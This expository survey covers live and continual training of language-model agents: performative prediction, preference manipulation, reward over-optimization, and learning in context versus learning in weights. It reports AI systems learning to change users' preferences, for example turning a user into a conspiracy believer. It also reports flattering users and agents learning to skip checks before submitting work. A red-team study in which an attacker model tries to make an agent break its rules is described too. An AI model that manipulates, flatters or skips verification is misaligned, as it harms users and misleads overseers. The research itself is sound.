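Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that change what they forecast. In their example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write *D*(*w*) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with weights *w* is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

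*w*ₜ₊₁ = the *w* that minimizes E[*ℓ*(*z*; *w*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*w*ₜ),

where *ℓ* is the model's error on a data point *z*. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a video platform that forecasts how long visitors will watch a video and displays videos with high forecasts more prominently. Suppose the average watching time is 10 + *e* · *f* minutes when the forecast is *f*, where the 10 comes from the video itself and *e* is the strength of the feedback. A model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average, so retraining changes the forecast from *f* to 10 + *e* · *f*. The stable forecast, which retraining leaves unchanged, is 10/(1 − *e*).

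With *e* = 0.5, forecasts that start at 10 go to 15, 17.5 and 18.75, halving the distance to 20 each time. With *e* = 1.2, they go from 10 to 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and keep growing. Feedback can also be negative, as when drivers take another road because of a traffic forecast. With *e* = −0.5, the forecasts go from 10 to 5 to 7.5, alternating above and below 6.67 and getting closer to it each time.

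The general theorem uses three numbers. The sensitivity *s* is an upper limit on how far the data can move per unit change in the weights. The curvature *c* is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and *b* is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the error changes. If *s* < *c*/*b*, retraining converges to the same stable point wherever it starts. In the video example, *c* and *b* are both 2 and *s* is the size of *e*, so the condition holds when *e* is between −1 and 1.

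Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the assumptions is dropped. For example, suppose a forecast can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no forecast is stable. Such thresholds are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools, where graduation rates jump at the cutoff below which students get extra help.

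### Ways around the condition

One option is to choose at random among several models instead of relying on one. Farina and Perdomo consider learning algorithms whose average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that a random mixture of the versions such an algorithm produces is stable however people respond, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture generates. Gradient descent is such an algorithm if the error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights. In the threshold example, small steps keep the forecast near one half, while complete refits make it jump from one extreme to the other.

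Hardt responds by penalizing large forecasts. A penalty of strength *δ* changes the next forecast to (10 + *e* · *f*)/(1 + *δ*). With *e* = 1.2 and *δ* = 0.5, the forecasts now settle at 33.3. This is far too low, because a forecast of 33.3 produces 50 minutes of watching. But a video with twice the appeal would get twice the forecast, so the videos are still ranked correctly, which may be enough for a platform that only needs the ranking.

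Neither reply makes the stable outcome a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest error when each model is scored on the data it produces. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that accurate forecasts are always achievable but often undesirable. For example, the bank's forecast that a customer will default can be perfectly accurate because the interest rate the bank set caused the default.

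A language-model agent doesn't meet the original conditions, because a neural network's error isn't a convex function of its weights. The guarantee for gradient descent doesn't apply for the same reason. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the conditions in terms of the model's predictions, which helps, but it still assumes that each round finds the best network for the current data. An update every five hours takes only a small step towards that network.

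No one knows how strongly programmers respond to changes in their assistant. In Hardt's model, three successive forecasts are enough to measure the feedback. If the forecasts are 10, 15 and 17.5, the changes are 5 and 2.5, and their ratio is 2.5/5, or 0.5. A company with a new checkpoint every few hours could try a similar calculation, but it would be unreliable if programmers' habits also changed for other reasons between checkpoints.

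An agent's actions also affect which situations it meets next. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to policies that change both the rewards and the environment, again assuming limited sensitivity. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops that assumption and finds that mixtures can always reach local stability but not always global stability. Local stability means that no alternative looks better when weighted by the situations the released policies meet, while global stability uses the situations the alternative would meet. An agent may therefore look as good as possible in its own logs even though a rather different policy would do better.

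Slow convergence is another obstacle. For convex errors, the gap from stability shrinks like 1/√*T* after *T* releases. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10,000 releases, or nearly six years at one every five hours. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents a method that needs far fewer releases for high accuracy, but how many it needs grows with the size of the model, and a language model has billions of weights.

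Hardt also covers language models trained on their predecessors' text, as happens when code written by an assistant ends up in the next training set. If 10% of each new set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the model's distance from the human distribution shrinks by a tenth per round and falls below 10% of its starting value after 22 rounds. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds the same mix each round, the distance shrinks only like *t*⁻⁰·¹ after *t* rounds, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten billion times as many rounds. Both results assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out the sampling errors that can make rare kinds of text disappear.

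### Rewards for changing the users

Suppose half of an assistant's users keep 60% of its edits and the other half keep 20%, for an average of 40%. If the fussier half stops using the product, the average rises to 60% without any improvement in the code.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study this kind of gain in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be harmless or even intended, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer. It becomes a problem when a learner is rewarded for changing its users although the developer wanted it to serve them. This incentive may be present but hidden, meaning the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training.

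They tested which training set-ups reveal it with a small game in which an agent plays against its own past. Cooperating, which stands for investing in changing the environment, lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the current reward counted and the intended behaviour was to defect.

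Ordinary policy-gradient training learned to defect. When the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when selection happened, so more of them survived. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also failed by learning to cooperate in three of five runs, even without a population. Its current action usually matched its last one, so cooperation tended to coincide with high rewards.

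In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good before it can benefit from changing its readers. The researchers designed the simulation so that articles change readers, so it can't show how strongly real readers respond.

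The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the later benefits of its actions go to another learner. It worked in nearly all versions of the small tests but not in the news simulation. It would also be hard to apply to a single central model, because all users' reactions update the same weights.

Live training of a language-model agent could reveal the incentive in two ways. First, if the developer gives one reward to a whole session, early actions get credit for making the programmer easier to satisfy later. Second, a company that tests several checkpoints on users and keeps the one with the best retention is doing by hand what population-based training does automatically. The selection is weaker because the company has far fewer candidates, but an update rule that uses only the next reaction doesn't remove that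 selection.

### Whose preferences should count

Sometimes a user sincerely likes the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting the reward depend on the user's state of mind, which the agent's actions can alter. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each later one at +100. If each score reflects Bob's views at the time, converting him yields a positive total from the third step.

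Counting only Bob's original preferences would protect him, but it fails in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the assistant starts, the same rule leads it to keep him a believer and to win him back if he changes his mind.

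Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules:

| Whose judgement counts | What speaks for it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | That user lives through the moment | It pays to turn users into people who are easier to please |
| The user at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | There seems to be no reason to influence anyone | Old preferences become locked in, even if the later user is miserable |
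| The user as they would have become without the AI | People can still develop naturally | The AI can't help them develop any further, and some influence still pays |
| The user at each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | This blocks influence directly | Often the agent may do nothing at all |
| The user's immediate reaction only | The agent has no reason to plan ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the agent is less capable |
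| One set of preferences chosen by the designer | The target is clear | Somebody has to choose, and the agent may still push the user away from it |
| Every possible version of the user, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | No version of the user loses | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Having an agent plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It rules out slow manipulation, but it also hides delayed harms. For example, clickbait looks good to an agent that plans only one step ahead, because the agent doesn't account for readers later losing trust in the service.

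Training every few hours on kept and undone edits comes closest to the first and sixth rules. Suppose a programmer gradually stops reading the assistant's edits and keeps more of them. The reward rises, even though the same programmer might have objected six months earlier. Frequent retraining doesn't correct this, because the new data comes from the programmer as they are now. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about locked-in preferences, noting that someone the system has already influenced may ask for more of the same.

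The analysis assumes that the designer knows how preferences change and can say what doing nothing would mean. Neither assumption holds for an assistant that a whole team uses all day. Carroll and colleagues answer that not knowing these things makes the choice even harder. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies that influence is neither bad nor avoidable, so developers should govern it openly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) proposes following legitimate changes, such as those that come from careful thought, and ignoring others. To do that, a developer has to know why someone's preferences changed, which a log of kept and undone edits doesn't record.

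### Pushing an imperfect reward too far

Even when users' preferences never change, a reward is only a proxy for what they want. Training on the proxy usually gives users better answers at first. With enough training, the answers start to get worse, because the policy has moved towards answers that the proxy overrates. Researchers call this over-optimization.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and training policies against weaker copies of its judgement. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score roughly follows

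*R*(*d*) = *d* · (*u* − *v* · log *d*),

where *u* and *v* depend on the size of the weaker model and on its training data. With *u* = 2 and *v* = 1, the gold score peaks at *d* = 2.72, has lost more than a quarter of its gain by *d* = 5, and is back to zero at *d* = 7.39. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

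How far a developer can safely optimize a model against a learned reward depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If a developer has a thousand comparisons and that number limits the gain, doubling the gain takes about a trillion (1,000⁴). In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

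The proof assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve and that people's choices reflect those rewards, apart from random noise. Live feedback supplies plenty of data, but it doesn't meet the second assumption. If programmers regularly keep code with a fault they can't see, collecting more of their reactions will only confirm the mistake. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 flattered users and showed how easily people can approve of poor answers.

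Frequent updates also make the KL limit harder to enforce. Suppose the limit allows a divergence of 0.01 between consecutive checkpoints, and a hundred updates in a row use all of it in the same direction. For a bell curve whose centre moves, divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the total divergence from the starting model is 100² × 0.01 = 100, not 1. At one update every five hours, this takes about three weeks. A penalty measured from a fixed starting model would prevent this drift, but also limit how much the agent can learn.

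*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when the proxy occasionally overrates an answer by an enormous amount. The policy can then get a huge reward from answers it gives so rarely that the KL divergence hardly changes. A bounded reward, such as a simple score for kept and rejected suggestions, prevents this failure, but ordinary over-optimization remains possible.

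*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the rise and fall in true reward in many simulated environments and offers two training methods that provably avoid the fall under its assumptions. A developer can also repair the reward, as Cursor had to when Composer picked up new habits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that training then adapts to the repaired reward, so the developer has to keep looking for new faults. With live training, each round of repair and adaptation takes hours instead of months.

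### Feedback on actions the agent never took

Suppose an assistant shows a suggestion only when it estimates a chance of acceptance above 25%. After a few unlucky attempts, it estimates 20% for Rust code, although Rust programmers would accept 40% of its suggestions. It stops making suggestions in Rust, so it logs no new reactions to them. Retraining then leaves the estimate at 20%, which makes the model stable by Perdomo and colleagues' definition. If it had overestimated the chance instead, it would have kept making suggestions, and the rejections would have lowered the estimate. Underestimates can therefore last much longer than overestimates.

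*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes logs of an old system's interactions as both biased and incomplete, because they contain too many of the actions the system favoured and don't record how people would have reacted to the rest. Reweighting helps only with the bias. The incompleteness is severe for a language model, since a particular edit of several hundred tokens may never appear in the log. The paper assumes a fixed log, but in live training every gap also affects the next model's actions. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) makes a similar point about uncertainty, which carries over from one round of retraining to the next.

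Exploration can fill some of these gaps in the log, but by giving some users worse responses. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a simulated user instead. Its assistant writes several drafts but shows only one, and the simulated user then generates the replies it would have given to the others. This fills the gaps as long as the simulated user reacts as real people would to drafts that no real person has read.

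## Laboratory comparisons of learning in context and learning in weights

The theories of repeated retraining assume that an agent learns through its weights. An agent can also learn by reading saved experience back into its context. Several groups compared the two methods in 2026, with conflicting results. In a study from November, keeping past attempts in context raised an agent's success rate by about 20 points, and weight updates added about two more points. In a study from June, learning in context gave no benefit, while weight updates nearly tripled the success rate.

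### Low-rank adapters

Both studies trained small adapters instead of the whole model. A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables called matrices. If a layer turns 4,096 input numbers into 4,096 output numbers, its matrix *W* holds 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes *W* and trains two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, beside it. For an input *a*, the layer's output becomes

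*h* = *W* · *a* + *B* · (*A* · *a*)

In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the matrix *A* reduces the input to eight numbers. The matrix *B* expands them to full length, and the layer adds the result to its ordinary output. Together, *A* and *B* have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, which is 0.4% of the number in the full matrix. The comparisons from June and November used 32 numbers instead of eight, which raises the share to 1.6%.

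Training usually starts with *B* at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Training an adapter also takes much less memory than training the whole model, because common training programs store two running averages for every weight they train, and an adapter has far fewer weights. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reports training 10,000 times fewer weights with a third of the memory. A company can load a new adapter into a running system within moments, but an adapter works only with the model it was trained with.

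### Self-distillation

A reward of 0 for a failed attempt doesn't show which token was wrong. A failed program, however, often prints an error message that does. To use such text, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). One step works like this:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The environment returns feedback, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, that attempt can serve as feedback too.
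3. The same model reads the question again together with the feedback, and computes how probable each token of its old answer is now. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that have become more likely with the feedback, and lowers the probability of those that have become less likely.

In one of their examples, the question asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." The advantage of a token *v* at any position is

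*A*(*v*) = log [*π*(*v* | question, feedback, answer so far) / *π*(*v* | question, answer so far)]

Suppose that after writing `n`, the model gives a plus sign a probability of 80% and a closing bracket 15%, and that the feedback changes these to 10% and 85%. The plus sign gets an advantage of log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 and the bracket one of +1.73. Earlier tokens such as `range` are about as likely as before, so their advantage is close to zero. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

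The model with the feedback acts as the teacher and the model without it as the student. If both changed at full speed, errors could compound. Hübotter and colleagues therefore updated the teacher slowly, averaging 99% old teacher with 1% new student after each step. Accuracy on contest programming problems peaked at 49.3% with this averaging and 36.1% without it, and training without it eventually broke down.

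On those problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO depends on a model that can use feedback. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters learned less from SDPO than from GRPO.

Hübotter and colleagues also compared learning in weights with learning in context on nine very hard problems. One copy of the model updated its weights after every 16 attempts. Another kept its weights fixed and read up to 32,000 tokens of feedback on its earlier attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, the first copy found a solution in 53.2% of cases and the second in 35.6%. A model that retried with no memory of earlier attempts succeeded in 41.5%. The second copy's context filled up after about 1,000 attempts, after which it lost its oldest feedback. The result favours updating weights for a long search on a single problem, but a coding assistant more often needs what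 it learned on one task to help with the next.

### Fourteen ways to adapt

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, tested that kind of transfer with Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks were 22 bug repairs in xarray, a Python library; 21 file tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps; 22 temperature measurements in ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory; and 44 corrections of faulty queries to a financial database. Tasks in the same environment share code, tools or data, so experience with one can help with another.

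The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers recorded its success rate before it learned from them. It then learned from these attempts and from one or two further rounds on the same task, which didn't count towards the score. Memorizing a task's answer therefore didn't help, and an agent could raise its score only by applying what it had learned from earlier tasks. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random task orders.

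Saved attempts could take up almost 76,000 tokens of context. The researchers tried saving either the best attempt from every round, even if it failed, or only one successful attempt per task. When the context was full, they tried either dropping the oldest attempts or not adding new ones. They combined each of these four context policies, and a fifth that saved nothing, with frozen weights, GRPO or SDPO. This gave 15 versions, including one that doesn't adapt at all. The table shows mean success rates in percent for the best context policy, which saved only successes and stopped adding when full.

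| Version | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO only | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

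The gain from context is large and beyond doubt for this model. GRPO's further gain of 2.2 points is less certain. It appeared in four of the five task orders, where it ranged from 0.4 to 6.7 points, and in AppWorld GRPO lowered performance. Choosing the best of 14 versions after seeing the results also makes the winner look better than it is. GRPO helped more when the saved examples included failures and the agent stopped saving new ones once it ran out of room. In that setup, GRPO added 6.3 points and improved results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. Weight updates may partly make up for poor examples in the context.

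### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Saved attempts made the agent quicker. In AppWorld, it soon stopped looking up how the tools worked because its context already contained working examples. The database agent also got quicker, partly because it submitted queries it had never run. On the last task of one run, none of its 16 attempts tested a query before submitting it, whereas all 16 attempts by the unadapted agent did. That task doesn't show the harm of skipping the test, since every version failed because the grader required the rows in an order that wasn't in the instructions.

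In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill between four people by requesting $29.75 from each of three roommates. In one attempt, the agent with saved examples requested $31.25 from each and submitted straight away. With GRPO added, it divided 119 by 4, sent the requests and read them back before submitting. All 16 of its attempts succeeded, compared with 10 of 16 without GRPO.

GRPO can restore such checks because it scores results. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, checking becomes more likely, even when the examples in the context omit it. SDPO may instead train the agent to skip checks, because its teacher is often given a successful solution before scoring the agent's attempt and so has little need to look anything up. Mirtaheri and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis. They didn't force agents to check or stop them from checking, so nobody knows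 how many failures the skipped checks caused.

They also retested one run's finished agents on tasks they had already seen, using the adapter and saved attempts both together and separately. On the xarray bugs, an agent with both solved 43.8%, compared with 32.1% for the adapter alone and 23.6% for the saved attempts with the original weights. In AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the original model. Clearing an agent's notes while keeping its new weights can therefore produce a system that nobody has tested. Moving notes between environments is also risky, since saved attempts from elsewhere improved the repair of xarray bugs but hurt performance in AppWorld.

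### An attacker that adapts

*CLaaS* (short for "continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Its agent, Qwen3-8B, had standing instructions with several rules, and another model won if it could make the agent break any of them. The attacker could send up to three messages and received feedback after each. The untrained agent kept all its rules in 54.3% of scenarios against one message, but in only 27.2% against three.

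The defender went through 100 such scenarios in five groups of 20. Afterwards, the version that kept feedback in context defended successfully in 24.1% of scenarios, and the version trained with SDPO in 75.2%. PPO reached 49.0%, and REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method without a value model, reached 43.9%. These scores include scenarios the defender had already learned from. On groups it hadn't reached yet, SDPO averaged 61.2% and context averaged 28.3%. These averages are fairer to compare with the November study.

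Each scenario happened only once, so GRPO had no group of attempts to compare. To learn more from each conversation, Fallah and colleagues put it in a replay buffer, a store from which training repeatedly draws random examples. Each update used 32 examples. If the buffer holds 128, each example has a one-in-four chance of being drawn for an update. An example that stays for five updates is then used about once, and one that stays for fifty is used about twelve times.

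Keeping examples for 25 updates instead of one raised final success with REINFORCE++ from 31.2% to 43.9%, but at 50 updates, training collapsed. As the model changes, old examples become less representative of what it would write, and small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long answer. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3 times as likely. REINFORCE++ reweighted old answers by this ratio but capped the weight at 2, so it undercorrected when the ratio exceeded 2, and the error grew with every update.

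SDPO rose from 45.3% with the shortest limit and was still improving at 50 updates. Fallah and colleagues attribute this to SDPO's teacher, which slowly follows the current model and so gives a better point of comparison than probabilities from an old version. Even with hardly any reuse, SDPO did far better than learning in context.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two groups used models of similar size and adapters of the same rank, but much else was different.

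| | Mirtaheri and colleagues | Fallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What tasks had in common | Code, tools or a database | The need to obey instructions under attack |
| Material to learn from | 32 attempts per task, or 48 with SDPO | One conversation per scenario, used repeatedly |
| What the context held | Whole attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens | Attack messages, verdicts and feedback, up to 20,000 tokens |
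| SDPO alone, before and after | 28.8% and 27.1% | 27.2% and 75.2% |

The tasks probably matter most. An agent that has read where xarray keeps a function can go straight to it without any training. The defender already had every rule it needed in its instructions, and it failed because it gave in to attacks. Each scenario also combined the rules differently, so a record of old attacks helped little against the next one. The November results also suggest that the tasks matter. On the database, where each query needed its own check, GRPO alone did about as well as the best context policy.

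The feedback for SDPO also differed. After every failure, the defender's teacher received feedback that the message had been an attack and that the standing instructions take priority. This advice applies to all 100 scenarios, so the updates could all change the weights in the same direction, whereas a successful repair of one xarray bug mostly helps with that bug. The November version of SDPO also made only three updates per task and had no replay buffer.

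Perhaps the defender could have learned in context from better material, since its record was full of hostile messages and contained no answers it could copy. The evidence on this is mixed. Hübotter and colleagues found that, on their hard programming problems, keeping only the feedback worked better than keeping the attempts too. However, nearly all of those attempts had failed, while the best policy in November kept only successes.

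Successes are also harder to collect in real use. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, but a programmer normally sees only one attempt. The November study may therefore overstate how well saved examples and GRPO would work in a live product. No one has yet tried putting whole successful defences in the June defender's context, or using a replay buffer in the November environments. Either test would help settle the disagreement.

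### What to keep from experience

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, separated the form of a lesson from where the agent stores it. Their models played two small puzzle games without knowing the rules. After a series of games, the model wrote down general lessons, such as likely rules and winning strategies. A copy that read these lessons taught a copy that didn't, much as in SDPO but without any reward. The trained model then played new games and wrote new lessons.

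In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved 7.5% of puzzles without experience. Reading whole past games raised this to 10.9%, and reading lessons raised it to 18.2%. Training the lessons into the model's weights gave 21.4%, but doing the same with whole games gave only 7.8%. Writing good lessons therefore mattered more here than whether they were in the context or the weights. Whole attempts were far more useful in the November study, probably because an old repair contains commands that the agent can reuse, while the moves from one Sokoban map rarely work on another.

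The games are tiny, and a few rules cover every map. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) used tasks closer to office work. Agents handled 97 banking tasks with simulated customers and about 700 policy documents to search. Their weights stayed frozen, but they wrote short rules into a shared store after each conversation. They attempted each task four times. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without the store. With the store, it succeeded in 10.3% when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and in 17.0% when it was also shown the correct actions after a failure. With such corrections, the success rate of Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

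Much of this gain came from meeting the same task again. In the first round, the store already held rules from earlier tasks, but Mistral Large solved only nine tasks with corrections, compared with six without a store. By the fourth round, the version with corrections solved 23. The simulated customers talked differently each time, so the agent couldn't just repeat a conversation, but it already had a rule for that exact situation. Each version ran only once, the study didn't test weight updates for comparison, and the researchers' company makes the memory system.

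Unlike adapters, notes can be moved between models. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large the banking rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had collected, its success rate rose to 28.9%, higher than with its own rules. But in a game called Frozen Lake, Dong and colleagues found that a model with 1.7 billion parameters did better with its own lessons (23.8%) than with those of a larger model (18.0%). The banking rules came from verified solutions, and Claude had collected many more of them than Mistral had. In the game, the larger model may have written down strategies that the smaller one couldn't carry out.

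### One model for several users

An update to shared weights affects every user, unlike notes, which stay with whoever wrote them. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the speed of learning. They simulated three users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated their preference in the opening message. The researchers counted sessions until the agent's first reply was right three times in a row.

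The method gets two signals from a user's reply. A judge model scores the agent's last action as good, bad or neutral. If the reply contains a correction, such as a complaint that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge also turns it into a hint for a self-teacher. Scores are available more often, but hints are more detailed. The agent learned faster from both signals together than from either alone.

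When all three users trained one model, the agent needed 10.3 sessions on average, against 14.5 and 14.9 for two memory tools. When each user trained a separate model, it needed 15.0, and the memory tools needed 15.1 each. Nearly all of the advantage of weight updates therefore came from sharing. But the three users asked for different kinds of work, so their preferences never conflicted. If two programmers wanted opposite styles for the same request, separate notes could satisfy both, but shared weights alone could not. The preferences were also easy to detect, for instance by the length of a reply, and Wang and colleagues did not test the agent with real users.

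### Do agents need weight updates at all?

The best-known case for learning from experience is David Silver and Richard Sutton's 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. As Dong and colleagues summarize it, agents should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world instead of from data prepared by people. An agent can do this by writing notes, without changing its weights. Fallah and colleagues go further and want experience to change the weights, because they regard context as too limited and short-lived for lasting improvement.

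Others expect a frozen model with good notes and a long context to be enough. Most of what an agent learns in a job is specific to that job, such as which folder holds the documentation or which language a client prefers, and these facts fit in notes that people can read and correct. On this view, a day's work gives too little data to train on, and improvements in general ability can wait for the next release, which can use the same notes.

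Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens and the current task takes up half of it. If the agent adds 10,000 tokens of permanent notes a day, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, a newer model that can shorten the notes may be available. The agent can also keep details in files that it opens only when necessary.

The experiments support part of this. Notes worked well when the agent lacked facts, but badly when it knew the rules and didn't follow them. Agents that saved whole attempts quickly ran out of space. By the end of the xarray bugs, an agent that dropped its oldest attempts still had examples from only about six of the 21 earlier tasks. The claim that there is too little data looks too strong, since 100 conversations were enough to transform the defender. But that required a narrow task and an automatic check of every answer, and agents have neither in an ordinary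 working day.

Supporters of notes predicted that notes would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without a breakthrough in live training. Events in 2026 have roughly matched that prediction, since the leading chatbots still combine frozen weights with stored text. Predictions that live weight updates would stay impractical have been less accurate, since Cursor was deploying such updates every few hours by March.

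None of these experiments updated the weights of a frontier model. Larger models tend to use context better, which favors learning from notes, but SDPO's lead over GRPO also grew with model size in Hübotter and colleagues' tests. It is unclear whether the most useful weight updates have to happen after release. In the November study, GRPO seems to have taught the agent to use its saved examples without skipping checks. A developer could try to teach that habit before release, using simulated series of related tasks, and then freeze the weights. If this worked as well, the skipped checks would be a reason to improve training before release, and the agent could keep learning through its notes.

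## Laboratory measurements of what new training erases

Updating an agent's weights can erase abilities it already had. In the November comparison of learning in context and in weights, agents that kept only their trained adapter did worse in AppWorld than the original model. To measure such losses, researchers train a model on one task and retest it on others. Most find that reinforcement learning erases less than supervised fine-tuning, but it can still erase a lot over a long series of updates.

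### Why a new task disturbs an old one

Because a network uses the same weights for all its skills, training a coding assistant only on Python can also change how it explains an error message or refuses a harmful request. The gradient measures only how each weight affects performance on Python, not on other tasks. Catastrophic forgetting happens when the update changes weights that another skill depends on.

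Suppose the weights start at a point where the error on an old task is as low as it can be. A small change then raises that error by roughly

½ · Σ *f*ᵢ · Δᵢ²

Here Δᵢ is the change in weight *i*, and *f*ᵢ, its Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to that weight. If two weights have sensitivities of 1 and 0.01, changing the first by 0.5 adds 0.125 to the old error, while changing the second by the same amount adds 0.00125.

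Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, measured how sensitive a robot model's earlier knowledge was to the changes a new task required. On a scale where the most sensitive weight counts as 1, the average was 0.02 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.16 for a network with 12 million. Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a large model has more room to learn something new without disturbing what it learned before. But size alone doesn't prevent forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on example answers, all three lost similar amounts of old ability for the same gain in new ability.

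### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, then compared what each method erased. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The supervised version learned to copy correct answers, which came from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry. The reinforcement learning version used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They tested both versions on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge and programming. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can, using the simpler policy-gradient method REINFORCE, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

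With almost any training method, a model that learns little also forgets little. The researchers therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, old abilities stayed nearly level as accuracy on the new task rose. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost old abilities in reaching similar accuracy, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses.

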